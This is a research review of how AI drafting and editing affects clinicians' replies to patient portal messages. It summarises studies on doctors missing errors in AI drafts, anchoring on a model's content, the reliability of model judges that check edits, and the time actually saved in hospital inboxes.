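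Another finding from the essays applies more easily to replies to patients. Even with minimal edits, the models used 31% to 56% fewer pronouns and 40% to 87% more adjectives. A surgeon might write, "I looked at your scan and I'm not worried." If the model changed this to "The scan is reassuring," it would replace the doctor's opinion with an impersonal fact. The reply would then sound more certain and less personal, which defeats the purpose of the edit.

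Long chains of edits are even less like editing a portal reply. Laban and colleagues built DELEGATE-52, the benchmark in which leading models corrupted about 25% of a document's content over 20 edits. Microsoft's *Further Notes on Our Recent Research on AI Delegation and Long-Horizon Reliability* describes it as a stress test of work with little human checking between steps, and says verification can reduce the damage in real products. In write-then-edit, the physician reads the text after a single edit.

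The closest condition in the benchmark used documents of about 1,000 tokens, or roughly 750 words. GPT-5.4 preserved 97.3% of their content after two edits and 91.4% after 20. If the first two edits did equal damage, each lost about 1.4%. At that rate, editing each Mayo reply once would damage about one fact in every 13 replies, since the replies contain 5.7 facts on average. The true rate for a light edit of such short replies should be lower.

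A few bad steps caused about 80% or more of each model's total loss. Each of them destroyed at least a tenth of the document, while many other steps were nearly perfect. The leading models mostly altered content, whereas weaker ones tended to delete it. If short edits fail in the same way, a surgeon could approve dozens of faithful replies before seeing one with a wrong instruction in place of the right one, and people find it hard to stay alert for errors that rare.

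### One changed word in a rewritten passage

A hospital could use another model to check each edit before the surgeon sees it. In November 2026, Kaliutau tested whether such checks can be trusted (*Same Change, Different Meaning*, 2026). The 80 test passages were general prose, not medical messages, but their range of 47 to 262 words includes the length of the average portal reply. Kaliutau changed the meaning of each passage in one place, for example by replacing "often" with "always" or "roughly" with "exactly".

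The judge models evaluated each planted change in two versions of the passage. In one, the rest of the passage was identical to the original. In the other, Gemma 4 31B had reworded all the other sentences but copied the altered sentence exactly. The judges had to decide whether each version preserved the original's meaning, and the correct answer was always no. They then judged the reworded passages again, using a checklist that covered every factual claim, qualification, negation, statement of possibility or necessity, frequency, scope and cause, with instructions to reject any change in certainty.

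| Judge model | Wrongly approved: one change only | Wrongly approved: same change in a rewrite | Wrongly approved: rewrite with checklist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 34 of 76 | 61 of 77 | 19 of 80 |
| GLM 5.3 Flash | 0 of 74 | 18 of 78 | 0 of 77 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 12 of 73 | 60 of 77 | 1 of 78 |
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 1 of 78 | 27 of 78 | 0 of 78 |

Every judge approved the same error more often when the surrounding text was also reworded. No judge caught a change in a rewrite after missing it when it was the only change. Kaliutau reviewed 24 of the rewrites and found another possible shift in meaning in 20 of them, which should have given the judges more reasons to reject them.

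DeepSeek's answers suggest that the checklist worked so well because it specified that changes such as "often" to "always" matter. With the checklist, DeepSeek rejected a passage in which "We often mistake familiarity for understanding" had become "We always mistake familiarity for understanding". It approved the same passage without the checklist and described the difference as a "minor 'often' to 'always' shift", so it had detected the change but considered it too small to matter.

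A judge that rejected everything would have scored perfectly on the altered passages. The only acceptable passages in the test were originals with a heading added, which are much easier to approve than a good paraphrase. Even so, GLM with the checklist accepted only 69 of the 77. Nobody knows how often a checklist would make these models reject a faithful, warmer version of a surgeon's reply.

### Do authors notice changes to their own text?

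The claim about checking concerns people, who might do better or worse than these model judges. Surgeons remember what they wrote, but in a full rewrite they, like the models, have to find the one change that matters among dozens of harmless ones.

No published experiment seems to have planted errors in edits of clinicians' own replies and counted how many the clinicians caught. Research on proofreading doesn't settle how well they would catch such errors. Psychologists disagree about whether people miss more errors in their own writing than in someone else's, and they have mostly studied typing mistakes and wrong words, not changes a machine made to the author's meaning.

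The closest experiment on reviewing a model's edits involved sales emails. In *Beyond the Chat*, Laban, Vig and colleagues (2023) asked office workers to improve an email and adapt it to a particular recipient with help from a language model of that time. In the first of two experiments, 12% of 200 edited documents contained a major factual error and another 28% contained minor ones. The second tested InkSync, an interface that warned people when a suggested edit would add new information and offered web searches for checking it. The checking procedure led people to accept 44% fewer inaccurate edits. A later audit of the model's text found up to 73% of the inaccurate edits.

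People who could refuse any edit therefore still accepted false ones, and prompting them to check helped considerably. The surgeon's job is easier in some respects, because an edited portal reply shouldn't contain any new facts, while adapting a sales email requires facts about the recipient that the writer may not know. But the participants had volunteered for an editing experiment and were not working through a full inbox. In the same project's survey of 64 workers, 17% said they copied a model's revised version whole.

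A writer's feeling that a text is still their own is also unreliable. Participants in *Can You Make It Sound Like You?* (2026) revised a model's text to match their personal style. Even when they felt it did, the result could still show traces of the model's style, and on average it remained closer to the model's writing than to theirs. They started from the model's text rather than their own, and the study measured style, not facts. But a surgeon who approves an edit because "that sounds like me" may be relying on a similar impression.

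It is therefore plausible but untested that surgeons catch more errors in an edit of their own reply than in a model's draft. The claim is weakest when the editor rewrites the whole reply. Surgeons don't have to catch every error for it to hold, since doctors also miss errors in models' drafts. The best reason to expect it, more than surgeons' memory of what they wrote, is that ordinary software can compare the edited reply with the original word by word, while a model's draft has no approved version to compare it with.

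### Highlighting, matching and checklists

InkSync is an example of change highlighting. The model returns a list of edits rather than a new document. Each edit contains a piece of the original text and its replacement, and the software discards any edit whose original text does not appear exactly in the draft. A standard algorithm then aligns the old and new words and colours the insertions and deletions. The writer accepts or dismisses each edit with a click.

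The model doesn't control the highlighting, so it can't leave a changed word uncoloured. InkSync's warnings about new information are less dependable because the model that proposes an edit also determines whether the edit gets a warning. If the model classified "is normal healing" as a mere rewording of "may be normal healing", it would give no warning.

Highlighting only helps if most of the text stays the same. In Kaliutau's reworded passages, a word-matching program could typically align only about 19% of the text outside the planted sentence. Almost the whole message would be coloured, so the surgeon would learn nothing from the highlighting. Mayo's rule to revise only what is necessary therefore helps with checking as well as accuracy, and HAILEY's sentence-by-sentence suggestions suit highlighting even better. For heavier rewriting, Kaliutau recommends showing the original phrase beside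 the edited sentence.

Exact matching is a narrower safeguard. A program lists the doses, dates, medicine names and negations in the surgeon's reply and looks for each one in the edited version. It can do the same for hedges such as "may" and "probably". The examples below show what such a program would catch and miss.

| Surgeon's text | Edited text | Result of matching | Has the meaning changed? |
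|---|---|---|---|
| "5 mg at night" | "50 mg at night" | Flagged | Yes |
| "may be normal healing" | "is normal healing" | Flagged, if "may" is on the list | Yes |
| "No cycling yet" | "Please hold off on cycling for now" | Flagged | No |
| "Take the antibiotic, not the ibuprofen" | "Take the ibuprofen, not the antibiotic" | Passed | Yes |
| "at the six-week visit" | "at your visit in six weeks" | Passed | Yes, if the operation was a month ago |

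Matching works best for doses and dates because there is no good reason to reword them. Software could block a reply until the surgeon had resolved any difference. Negations and hedges are harder to check because editing for kindness often softens a blunt "no", and each such change would set off a false alarm. The software would also have missed Claude Haiku's reversal of the student's argument, because both versions contain "do not outweigh".

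A checklist can cover some of what matching misses, such as a swapped comparison, a changed cause or a claim that now applies to everyone. Kaliutau's results support giving the checklist to a checking model, preferably one that did not write the edit. It might not help a surgeon, though. Checking that the dose, the date, each "no" and the degree of certainty are unchanged takes only a few seconds, but a tired surgeon could start approving everything, as with HAILEY's buttons. It would make more sense to show the surgeon only the sentences that the software or the checking model has flagged.

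A hospital could test this on its own staff by adapting Kaliutau's design. It would change one "may" to "is" in each of a sample of edited replies, ask the surgeons who wrote the originals to approve them, and intercept the altered messages before they reached patients. Comparing light edits with full rewrites, with and without highlighting, would show how much rewording the surgeons can check reliably.

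## Experiments in which the model drafts and the doctor edits

In *Opportunities and risks of artificial intelligence in patient portal messaging in primary care* (2025), Biro and colleagues tested how well doctors catch errors in AI-written drafts. They gave 20 primary care physicians 18 simulated patient messages, each with a draft reply, and planted an error in four of the drafts. The physicians edited the drafts as they saw fit and "sent" them.

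### Four faulty drafts

The physicians came from 13 clinics in the Baltimore and Washington area, according to PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*. Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages* lists the errors:

- The name of a medicine contained a typing mistake.
- The advice on COVID-19 vaccination was out of date.
- A patient described signs of a possible blood clot, and the draft did not treat them as urgent.
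- A child had signs of diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening complication of diabetes, and the draft gave general advice about stomach viruses.

For each of the four errors in the AI drafts, 13 to 15 of the 20 physicians failed to make an adequate correction, according to epocrates' *AI tools help draft patient messages but may introduce critical errors* (2025). Only five dealt with a child's ketoacidosis, and only one corrected all four errors.

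Depending on the error, 35% to 45% of the physicians sent the faulty draft unchanged. That is seven to nine people, so at least four others must have edited each draft without correcting the error. A hospital that treated edits as evidence of careful reading would be wrong about those physicians.

In a survey afterwards, 90% of the physicians said they trusted the AI's performance and 75% considered the drafts safe to use, although 19 of the 20 had sent at least one reply containing an error.

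Biro and Ratwani suggest several explanations in *Research Explores the Value of Rapid Testing of AI in Healthcare*, including automation bias and the related problem of automation complacency. People monitor a system less closely as it becomes more reliable, and 14 of these 18 drafts had no serious errors. If complacency is part of the explanation, physicians might catch an even smaller share of errors when only one draft in a hundred is faulty.

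The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes two ways in which automation misleads people. They act on its incorrect advice, or they overlook a problem because it did not flag it. The blood clot and the ketoacidosis are examples of the second, which is harder to catch by reading the draft. Advice about stomach viruses can be accurate and still be the wrong answer for this child. If the cyclist mentions at the end of his question about riding that one calf has been swollen since Tuesday, a draft that gives sensible advice only about cycling gives the surgeon no reason to think about the calf.

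Biro and Ratwani propose that software highlight critical parts of a draft, such as the names of medicines. Highlighting could have helped with the typing mistake, but not with the draft about stomach viruses, because that draft didn't mention ketoacidosis.

The experiment had no control group of physicians answering the same messages without drafts. Some of the 15 who missed the ketoacidosis might have missed it anyway, so the results can't show how many errors the drafts caused. Biro and Ratwani do not name the model that wrote the drafts, but this matters less than usual because the experiment measured how physicians handle errors, not how often a model makes them.

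Even with that gap, the result supports having the clinician write first. A physician who starts with a blank page reads the parent's message without a stomach virus already in mind, though the physician may still think of one. The result also provides a benchmark for the claim about checking. To meet it, clinicians using write-then-edit would have to miss clearly fewer than two-thirds of comparable errors.

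### Replies that resemble the draft

For *The effect of using a large language model*, Chen, Guevara and colleagues (2024) recruited six radiation oncologists at Brigham and Women's Hospital in Boston to write replies with and without a draft. GPT-4 wrote 100 short patient histories, each with a question from the patient, and an oncologist on the research team corrected them. In the first stage, each participant answered 26 questions unaided. In the second, each edited GPT-4's draft replies to 26 other questions without being told who or what had written the drafts.

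*The impact of responding to patient messages with large language model assistance* (Chen, Guevara and colleagues, 2023), an earlier version of the paper, includes an example in which a man two weeks into chemotherapy and radiotherapy for lung cancer asks whether his tiredness is normal. The manually written sample answer includes questions about other symptoms and which tasks he finds difficult, then an explanation of when this kind of fatigue usually peaks. GPT-4's draft contains no questions, only five numbered tips on topics such as naps, food and exercise, and an instruction to contact his oncologist if the fatigue gets worse.

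The participants rated each draft as they edited it. They considered the risk of harm low in 82.1% of the 156 ratings, and would have sent the draft unchanged in 58.3%. But they thought an unedited draft could cause severe harm in 11 ratings (7.1%) and death in one (0.6%). Most of the potentially harmful drafts were wrong or unclear about how urgent the problem was, though their general medical information was usually correct.

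| | Written unaided | GPT-4's draft | Draft after editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average length in words | 34 | 169 | 160 |
| Reading ease (higher is easier) | 67 | 45 | 46 |
| Agreement between doctors on content (kappa) | 0.10 | – | 0.52 |

The edited replies were almost as long and as hard to read as the drafts. The researchers also recorded which of ten kinds of advice or information each reply contained. The edited replies did not differ significantly in content from the drafts, but both differed clearly from the replies the doctors had written themselves.

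The doctors' own replies more often told the patient to come in, or said what the doctor would do next, such as ordering a test. The drafts contained more education, more advice on managing at home and more plans for what to do if things got worse. Under the coding rules, "come in today" counted as a recommendation for an urgent visit, while "come in if it gets worse" counted as a contingency plan. The second leaves the patient to judge how serious the symptom is, which is often what he was asking the doctor.

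This looks like anchoring, the tendency to stay close to the first answer one sees. Chen and colleagues suggest that the doctors may have adopted the model's assessment of the case instead of using the model to phrase their own. Write-then-edit is intended to have doctors use the model for phrasing. Harvard Medical School's *Responding to patient messages using LLMs* calls the result "pre-clinical evidence of anchoring", which is reasonable because the study was a simulation with six doctors.

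Part of the resemblance has more innocent explanations. Deleting a helpful paragraph takes effort, and a doctor might leave in advice about naps because it is good advice that doctors never have time to type. The doctors also changed some drafts a great deal, editing more heavily when they considered a draft harmful or unacceptable. The phrases they typically added included "to come in", so they were evidently correcting the drafts' passivity, though perhaps not enough.

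Edited replies recommended urgent care less often than unaided ones. This is the most worrying difference, but also the least certain, because 56 of the questions had two sets of answers and the difference was statistically significant with only one of them. However, the doctors considered the patient's condition severe in 34% of ratings while editing and 22% while writing, so they did not think the cases were milder when editing. Both stages used the same 100 cases.

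The doctors believed that a human had written 31% of the drafts, and they edited those less than the drafts they attributed to an AI. The drafts they took for human work may have been better. But if doctors check a text less carefully when they think a colleague wrote it, they might check it even less carefully when they think of it as their own.

The rise in agreement between doctors could be good or bad. A correct draft brings doctors who would have given incomplete advice up to the same standard, but a wrong one may lead several doctors to make the same mistake. Without drafts, two oncologists answering the same question agreed little more than would be expected by chance on what kinds of advice to include, which is also a problem for write-then-edit. Writing first would keep their judgements independent but would not ensure that both were good.

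Records from a real inbox show a faint sign of the same problem. In *Retrieval-Augmented Guardrails for AI-Drafted Patient-Portal Messages*, Chen, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2025) ran an automatic checker on 1,570 AI drafts at Stanford. It flagged 0.27 errors per draft in the 132 drafts that clinicians used and 0.69 in those they discarded, so clinicians avoided many of the bad ones. They were good at rejecting drafts with the wrong name or another patient's data. But failures to send the patient for more urgent care were slightly more common in the drafts they used.

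The evidence for that last finding is weak. The drafts that clinicians used contained only 36 flagged errors in total, clinicians may have corrected some of them before sending, and the checker's labels fully matched a physician's on only half of 100 test messages. But the finding is consistent with the two simulations, in which clinicians also had the most difficulty with what a draft left out.

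### Cataract questions answered three ways

The third experiment gives less support to having the doctor write first. In *Editing with AI*, Sharma, Ramjee and colleagues (2025) worked with nine ophthalmologists at an Indian eye hospital, all of whom performed at least ten cataract operations a week. The doctors answered 144 common questions about cataract surgery by writing from scratch, editing GPT-4o's draft directly, or telling GPT-4o what to change in its draft. Three doctors answered every question, with a different method each, which produced 432 answers.

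Two other doctors then rated each answer for accuracy, completeness and likelihood of harm, without knowing how their colleague had produced it.

| | Written from scratch | Draft edited directly | Draft changed by instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average time per answer | 52.0 seconds | 27.9 seconds | 46.4 seconds |
| Average time when the doctor changed the draft | – | 50.2 seconds | 85.3 seconds |
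| Average length in characters | 90 | 335 | 352 |
| Drafts the doctor changed | – | 34 of 144 (23.6%) | 51 of 144 (35.4%) |
| Answers rated harmful | 14 of 144 | 7 of 144 | 5 of 144 |

Both methods that began with a draft beat writing from scratch on all three ratings. Few answers were harmful, but the average harm ratings also differed significantly, and doctors considered the answers their colleagues wrote from scratch the most dangerous.

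Almost all of the time savings came from drafts that doctors accepted unchanged. When a doctor edited a draft directly, answering took about as long as writing a reply without one. Judging from the averages, doctors spent about 21 seconds on each draft they accepted unchanged. Those drafts were roughly 60 words long and take about 15 seconds to read at an ordinary pace, so doctors had little time to consider whether each statement was right.

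Doctors were right to approve many of the drafts, since the questions were routine and they knew the answers. But some admitted to approving advice they would have written differently. One draft told the patient to wait a week before washing the hair, and the doctor would have said two. "I didn't edit this as it's not completely wrong," the doctor said. Without a draft, the doctor would have had to decide how long this patient should wait, rather than answer the easier question of whether a week was acceptable.

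The patient may not have been worse off. A week may be just as safe if two weeks was only the doctor's habit, and a hospital might prefer all its surgeons to give the same advice. But if the doctor had a reason for two weeks, the patient lost the benefit of the doctor's experience. In both cases, the number the patient received came from GPT-4o. Another doctor in the study worried about the drafts' effect over time, saying they "can manipulate our thinking".

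The doctors caught several plain errors. GPT-4o answered no when asked whether cataract surgery involves putting a needle in the eye, and two doctors independently corrected it. Another doctor objected to GPT-4o's advice to fast for six hours before the operation. That is usual before a general anaesthetic, but most cataract patients have a local one and need to fast for only two hours.

The instruction method is the closest of the three to write-then-edit, because the doctor reviews changes that a model has made on request. Sharma, Ramjee and colleagues found five cases in which GPT-4o made the wrong change, such as removing the second sentence when a doctor had told it to remove the third. The interface showed additions in green and deletions in red, which helped doctors notice and reverse these errors. This is modest support for highlighting changes, although the doctors were looking for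 a specific change they had just requested. An unrequested change from "may be" to "is" would be harder to spot.

### Longer answers and higher ratings

Differences in length could also explain the ratings. The answers that doctors wrote from scratch averaged 90 characters, or about 15 words, roughly a quarter the length of the others. The statistical analysis compared the three methods without adjusting for length.

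Length must explain much of the difference in completeness, because 15 words can't cover what to do and what to avoid after an operation. One doctor said that they constantly worried about having forgotten something when writing from scratch. A draft works as a checklist, which a doctor who writes first doesn't have.

Length could affect the harm ratings in two ways. Raters may trust an answer more because it is longer and more polished, as they may have done in the forum study. But a short answer can be dangerous because of what it omits. One answer that raters considered inaccurate and harmful told the patient that complete bed rest was unnecessary and normal activities could resume. A few more words about lifting, swimming and rubbing the eye might have made it safe. If longer answers are safer because they include such details, they deserve their better ratings, and adjusting for length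 would hide a real benefit.

Two other results suggest that length isn't the only factor. Answers that doctors revised by instructing the model were rated less harmful than those they edited directly, although the two were about equally long. Hu and colleagues also describe an experiment in which lay readers were more satisfied with longer replies from clinicians, but not with longer replies from GPT-4 or two Stanford tools. Perhaps extra words help a very short reply but add little to one that already covers the subject.

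The ophthalmologists' behaviour was inconsistent. When they edited drafts, they most often deleted material, and several said that patients want short, direct answers. But when the same doctors rated their colleagues' work, they gave higher scores to the methods that produced long answers. No patients rated the answers, so we can't tell from this experiment which preference patients share.

It would be fairer to give doctors who write from scratch a target of 60 words, or to cut the drafts to 15 words. Until someone tests this, the safest reading is that GPT-4o's drafts reminded doctors of useful things they would otherwise have left out, and that some unknown part of the drafts' advantage comes from polish.

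Longer replies are not always safer, either. In the cancer experiment, the additional 126 words came with fewer instructions to see a doctor.

### The doctor's text as the standard

An editor could have made the ophthalmologists' unaided answers warmer, scored 1.00 for both recall and precision on the Mayo fact check, and still left 14 harmful answers. Starting from GPT-4o's drafts would have cut that number by at least half.

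In write-then-edit, a model that followed Mayo's rules would leave a 15-word answer incomplete. If it broke them, it might add the missing warning about swimming, or it might add dangerous advice.

Other experiments also suggest that a physician's unaided reply is an imperfect standard. In *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI* (2025), supervising physicians reviewed messages to patients after simulated consultations. They saw a clinically significant reason to edit 45% of the messages by g-AMIE, an experimental AI system that interviews patients, and 41.7% of those by other physicians.

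The cataract result may not extend to questions that depend on a patient's chart. The questions were general ones from a hospital chatbot, such as whether patients need complete rest after surgery, and neither GPT-4o nor the doctors had a patient's record to consult. A model's draft should do best under these conditions. The cataract questions resemble the 14 general questions in the Mayo sample more than the 149 that needed the patient's chart.

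Doctors may also write less carefully for an experiment than for their own patients. The Mayo physicians' real replies averaged 66 words, while the ophthalmologists wrote about 15 and the oncologists 34. If researchers compare a model's polished drafts with replies that doctors wrote hastily for a study, the drafts will look better than they would in a clinic.

One ophthalmologist explained that the right advice on swimming depends on where the patient lives, because patients in the city swim in pools while some rural patients swim in borewells. GPT-4o's drafts included no local details like this, and the prompt did not specify that the patients were in India. Doctors had to change prices from dollars to rupees and replace the name of one operation with the name their patients knew. A better prompt would fix the currency, but it would not supply details about individual patients, such as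 where they swim.

### The untested workflow

None of the three experiments had a model edit a reply that the doctor had written. They can show that drafts influence doctors, but not that an edited version of the doctor's own reply would be safer.

Sharma, Ramjee and colleagues propose that a future system let doctors write an answer and have a language model improve the grammar. This editing would be more cautious than Mayo's, since correcting grammar requires no new sentences.

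An earlier experiment came close to a third possibility, in which the doctor writes first and then sees a draft. Tailor, Dalvin and colleagues (2024), in *A Comparative Study of Responses to Retina Questions*, had 13 retina specialists write answers to common questions and then edit ChatGPT-4's draft for the same question. The edited drafts received the best overall ratings for quality, according to Hu and colleagues, and took less time than writing. The time saving is hard to interpret because the specialists had already thought about each question. But settling on their own answer first may have given them some protection against anchoring on the model's, and they could then use the draft to find what they had forgotten. Trials of diagnosis have compared having the doctor or the model go first, but this experiment used only one order.

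All these experiments used models that are old by December 2026 standards, and drafts have improved since. Cao, Mastroleo and colleagues (2026), in *Retrospective Comparison of Radiation Oncology Patient Message Responses*, had six clinicians rate drafts for 51 messages without knowing which system wrote them. Drafts from Epic's tool averaged 2.95 out of 5 for quality, compared with 4.27 for a system the hospital ran itself using GPT-4.1 and 4.39 for one using Gemini 2.5 Pro. The clinicians also expected the newer drafts to need much less editing. Cao and colleagues did not measure editing time or establish that the drafts were safe.

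Better drafts contain fewer errors for a doctor to miss, which weakens the case for having the doctor write first. But they also give doctors less reason to read closely, so a larger share of the remaining errors may reach patients. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, automation bias varies with the task, the interface and who is accountable for the result, so which effect is larger will depend partly on the setting.

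A fourth method would be easy to add to the cataract experiment. The doctor would write an answer, a current model would edit it, and the doctor would approve the result. The same kind of blinded raters could then judge whether the edit removed any of the harm they found in unaided answers, or only made the answers sound kinder. This method would probably take longer than approving a model's draft unchanged, since writing alone took 52 seconds and reading the edit would add several more. The gap would be much smaller for drafts that need changes, because those took 50 seconds. Guo and colleagues report that clinicians have had to edit nearly all the drafts they used in live inboxes, so the comparison with edited drafts may be more realistic.

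## AI drafts in hospital inboxes

Hospitals have used draft-then-review with real patients since 2023, so there are now figures for how much time it saves outside a simulation. A hospital that chose write-then-edit would give up that saving.

### How a draft reaches the clinician

When a patient's message arrives, the EHR software sends it, with instructions and some information from the chart, to a language model, which drafts a reply. Stanford Medicine (2024) reported that in a five-week pilot of 162 primary care and gastroenterology clinicians at Stanford in 2023, the draft appeared in the clinician's inbox within seconds. The patient receives nothing until the clinician presses send.

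The model may have access to very little of the chart. *Use of a Medical Communication Framework to Assess the Quality* describes primary care clinics where the model had access to the patient's medication records but not the doctors' notes. There, a draft for the cyclist would reflect his prescriptions but not how his wound looked last week. Cao and colleagues explain that some hospitals are building their own systems that retrieve more of the record. Most live pilots have used GPT-4, so the figures below probably describe models much older than those of December 2026.

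### Most drafts go unused

*Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (Mandal et al., 2025) uses software logs for 75 health professionals at NYU Langone, a New York health system, from October 2023 to August 2024. Staff used the AI drafts 19.4% of the time. The rate rose from 12% to 20% as NYU Langone improved the prompt.

Replies that began with an AI draft had a 6.76% shorter turnaround time, a saving of about 20 seconds, according to TechTarget's *AI-drafted patient portal messages save 7% on response times*. This implies an average turnaround of about five minutes, so the figure seems to measure how long staff worked on a message, not how long the patient waited.

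The software wrote a draft for every message, but 80% of the messages never got a reply. If the 19.4% refers to replies, then staff used about four of every 100 drafts and saved about 80 seconds in total. Mandal and colleagues estimate that reading a draft as well as the patient's message takes 135% longer than reading the message alone. A message of 82 words, the Mayo average, takes about 20 seconds to read, so the draft would add roughly 28 seconds. Reading three unwanted drafts in full would therefore use up the time saved by the four useful ones, but it isn't certain from the logs whether staff read that many.

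The obvious remedy is to generate drafts only for messages likely to benefit from them, as the researchers suggest in NYU Tandon's *New research reveals uptake of AI-powered messaging in healthcare settings*. Even a crude filter could help if it recognised messages that need no answer.

Results at other hospitals have been similar. In the Stanford sample that Chen and colleagues checked for errors, clinicians had used only 8% of the drafts. In *AI-Generated Draft Replies Integrated Into Health Records and Physicians’ Electronic Communication*, Tai-Seale, Baxter and colleagues (2024) studied 122 physicians at the University of California San Diego. They found that drafts were associated with longer reading times and longer replies, but no change in the time spent replying.

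NYU Stern reports that physicians at NYU preferred concise, neutral drafts, while support staff were more receptive to warm ones. This complicates write-then-edit, because the editor mainly adds warmth. A physician who dislikes warm drafts may also reject warm edits or stop asking for them.

AI drafts also let NYU pass more messages to support staff, TechTarget reports. Write-then-edit can't easily do the same. A medical assistant could write the first version of a reply, but a model that only edits wouldn't supply any medical knowledge the assistant lacked.

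### Having the tool and using it

The largest of these studies covers 983,154 first replies by 1,542 clinicians at Columbia University Irving Medical Center between March 2023 and May 2025. Columbia introduced Epic's draft tool across the organisation in December 2024. Yesil (2026) reports in *AI Portal Replies Do Not Always Save Time* that turnaround time was 8.6% longer once the tool was available, but 29.5% shorter when a clinician used it for a reply. Overton (2026) emphasised the shorter time in the title *AI-drafted responses to patient messages linked to faster reply times*, while Yesil opened with the delay.

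Both results can be true. If replies that used a draft were faster and the average was still slower, replies written without a draft must have slowed down by more than 8.6%. Unwanted drafts may have contributed, but so may a growing number of messages or a change in staffing. Clinicians may also have chosen drafts mainly for easy questions, which they would have answered quickly anyway. So neither percentage is a good estimate of the tool's effect. A hospital could get a good estimate by switching drafts on for a random half of its messages.

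Overall, the tool did not significantly change the share of replies that clinicians sent after hours (a difference of 0.61 percentage points). Using a draft was associated with a 3.67-point lower share of after-hours replies for questions about test results that arrived during the day, and a 4.52-point higher share for messages that arrived outside working hours. Yesil suggests that a ready-made draft makes it easier to answer from home. These results changed with the definition of working hours, so they are less certain than one would expect from a study this large. If they are right, drafts lead clinicians to send some replies sooner, in the evening, when a tired doctor may be less likely to notice a missing warning.

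*Physician edits to artificial intelligence (AI)-generated messages to patients* (Xi, 2026) summarises a study by Poursoltan and colleagues of how physicians changed AI-written drafts. Messages in which physicians changed the clinical interpretation took the most time per message, but changes to scheduling took the most time in total because they were so frequent.

A better connection to the clinic's calendar could remove much of the scheduling work. Interpreting results is harder to speed up, because the physician has to work out what a result means for this patient. Write-then-edit still requires that work, but it spares the physician from first reading an interpretation that turns out to be wrong.

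### Counting additions and deletions

Seegmiller and colleagues at Dartmouth tried to measure editing load, which is how much a clinician must add to and delete from a draft before sending it. They trained models on most of a set of 146,000 real exchanges from a rural US health system, then tested them on separate sets of messages with clinician replies.

Their program splits the clinician's reply into sentences and uses a judge model to check whether the draft contains matching content for each one. The clinician can keep the parts of the draft that match. Reply sentences without a match count as expected additions, and leftover draft content counts as expected deletions. The judge, a version of Llama 3 8B trained for the task, matched human experts' judgments 96% of the time.

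Suppose the surgeon wants to send the cyclist four sentences, and the model's draft has eight. Two of the eight match what the surgeon wants to say. The surgeon must then add two sentences and delete six. The score is the same F1 as in the Mayo fact check, which can also be written in terms of edits:

Edit-F1 = 2 × matches ÷ (2 × matches + additions + deletions)

Here it is 4 ÷ (4 + 2 + 6), or 0.33. Seegmiller and colleagues interpret this as a 33% reduction in editing, assuming that an addition and a deletion take equal effort.

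The best commercial model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 0.26 when its prompt explained the kinds of content a good reply can contain. The best small model the researchers trained, a version of Qwen3-8B, scored 0.25. The claim that such models would cut editing by 25% to 26% comes from these scores. The test used 100 partly synthetic messages, which paid clinicians had answered without the time pressure of a real clinic.

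The claim is easy to misread because the formula compares editing the draft with deleting it sentence by sentence and writing a new reply. In the example, the 33% is a reduction from 12 edits to eight. The 12 edits are eight deletions, one for each sentence of the draft, and the four sentences the surgeon would write. In practice, a surgeon who ignored the draft would write the four sentences and delete nothing.

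Gemini's drafts had an average recall of 0.43 and an average precision of 0.20. For every ten sentences the clinician wanted, the draft supplied roughly four, left six to write, and contained about 17 others to delete. The clinician has to read all 21 or so sentences to find the four worth keeping. This could still save time, because deleting is much quicker than writing. But the 26% figure doesn't show that Gemini's drafts would save any time compared with writing the reply from scratch.

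In Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients*, Tim Burdick, a family doctor and co-author, guesses that drafts will substantially help only once physicians edit less than 30% of the content. Even Gemini's drafts need far more editing than that. Burdick also says the team's training method could save a busy clinician an hour or two a day. That seems too optimistic, since the average US physician spends less time than that on the inbox in a full day of appointments. The researchers have not yet measured how long doctors take to edit the drafts.

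### Drafts that answer when they should ask

Part of the mismatch comes from the content of the models' replies. The table shows how often replies contained each kind of content, averaged over the three test sets. The three models, all small, are Llama 3 8B, Aloe-8B (a medical version of Llama 3 8B) and Qwen3-8B.

| Content | Clinicians' replies | Models without adaptation | Models after the team's training |
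|---|---|---|---|
| Question about symptoms | 36% | 2% | 29% |
| Question about medicines | 30% | 5% | 20% |
| Medical assessment | 34% | 89% | 28% |
| Treatment plan | 19% | 82% | 31% |
| Empathy | 85% | 94% | 99% |

The unadapted models almost always gave an assessment but almost never asked for the information they would need to make one. Seegmiller and colleagues attribute the excess assessments and plans to how developers train models to be helpful. A model trained to give complete answers will tend to do so even when a sensible doctor would ask a question first.

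In Dartmouth's example, a 32-year-old woman taking an acid reflux drug wrote that she was constantly nauseous. The model suggested that the medicine might require some changes to her diet, while the physician asked whether she could be pregnant. This draft, like the one about the child's ketoacidosis in the Baltimore and Washington experiment, contained reasonable advice for a different problem.

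The gap may be smaller in ordinary practice. The clinicians who replied to 400 of the 700 test messages had guidance that listed questions as part of a good reply. After training on 144,000 real exchanges without that guidance, the models still asked each type of question only 2% of the time, which suggests that busy clinicians don't ask often either. The team's own method did much better. It trained the models on pairs of better and worse replies, using software agents to improve the replies for each kind of content.

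*Use of a Medical Communication Framework to Assess the Quality* reviewed 201 AI-written replies in primary care and also found that questions were missing. Of the 139 replies to general messages, it rated 52 as falling short on gathering information and 42 as doing it well. The model's prompt had already been improved several times.

This is an advantage of writing first, because the physician decides whether to ask a question before seeing a plausible answer. But an editor can't make up for a physician who forgets to ask. Mayo's refined prompt doesn't allow new follow-up, so a model that followed it would return a friendlier reply with the same omission.

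Seegmiller and colleagues mention that the software could instead remind the clinician of a kind of content, such as a question about symptoms, without supplying any wording. A surgeon who wrote "No cycling until the six-week visit" could see a prompt to consider asking about pain and decide whether it was relevant. The surgeon would still control the content and would have some of the checklist that the ophthalmologists liked in GPT-4o's drafts.

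### Another clinician's reply is no better

For 40 of the messages, the researchers collected replies from three clinicians and treated each one as a draft for the others. The average score was 0.24, slightly below Gemini's 0.26. By this measure, a clinician would have to edit a colleague's reply about as much as Gemini's.

Disagreement between clinicians therefore explains part of the low scores, and a better model can't remove that part without learning what each clinician prefers. The clinicians agreed more on the kinds of content to include, with a score of 0.62, but agreement was only 0.07 for treatment plans and 0.06 for plans in case symptoms change. Some said that telling patients what to do if things get worse burdens them more than it helps.

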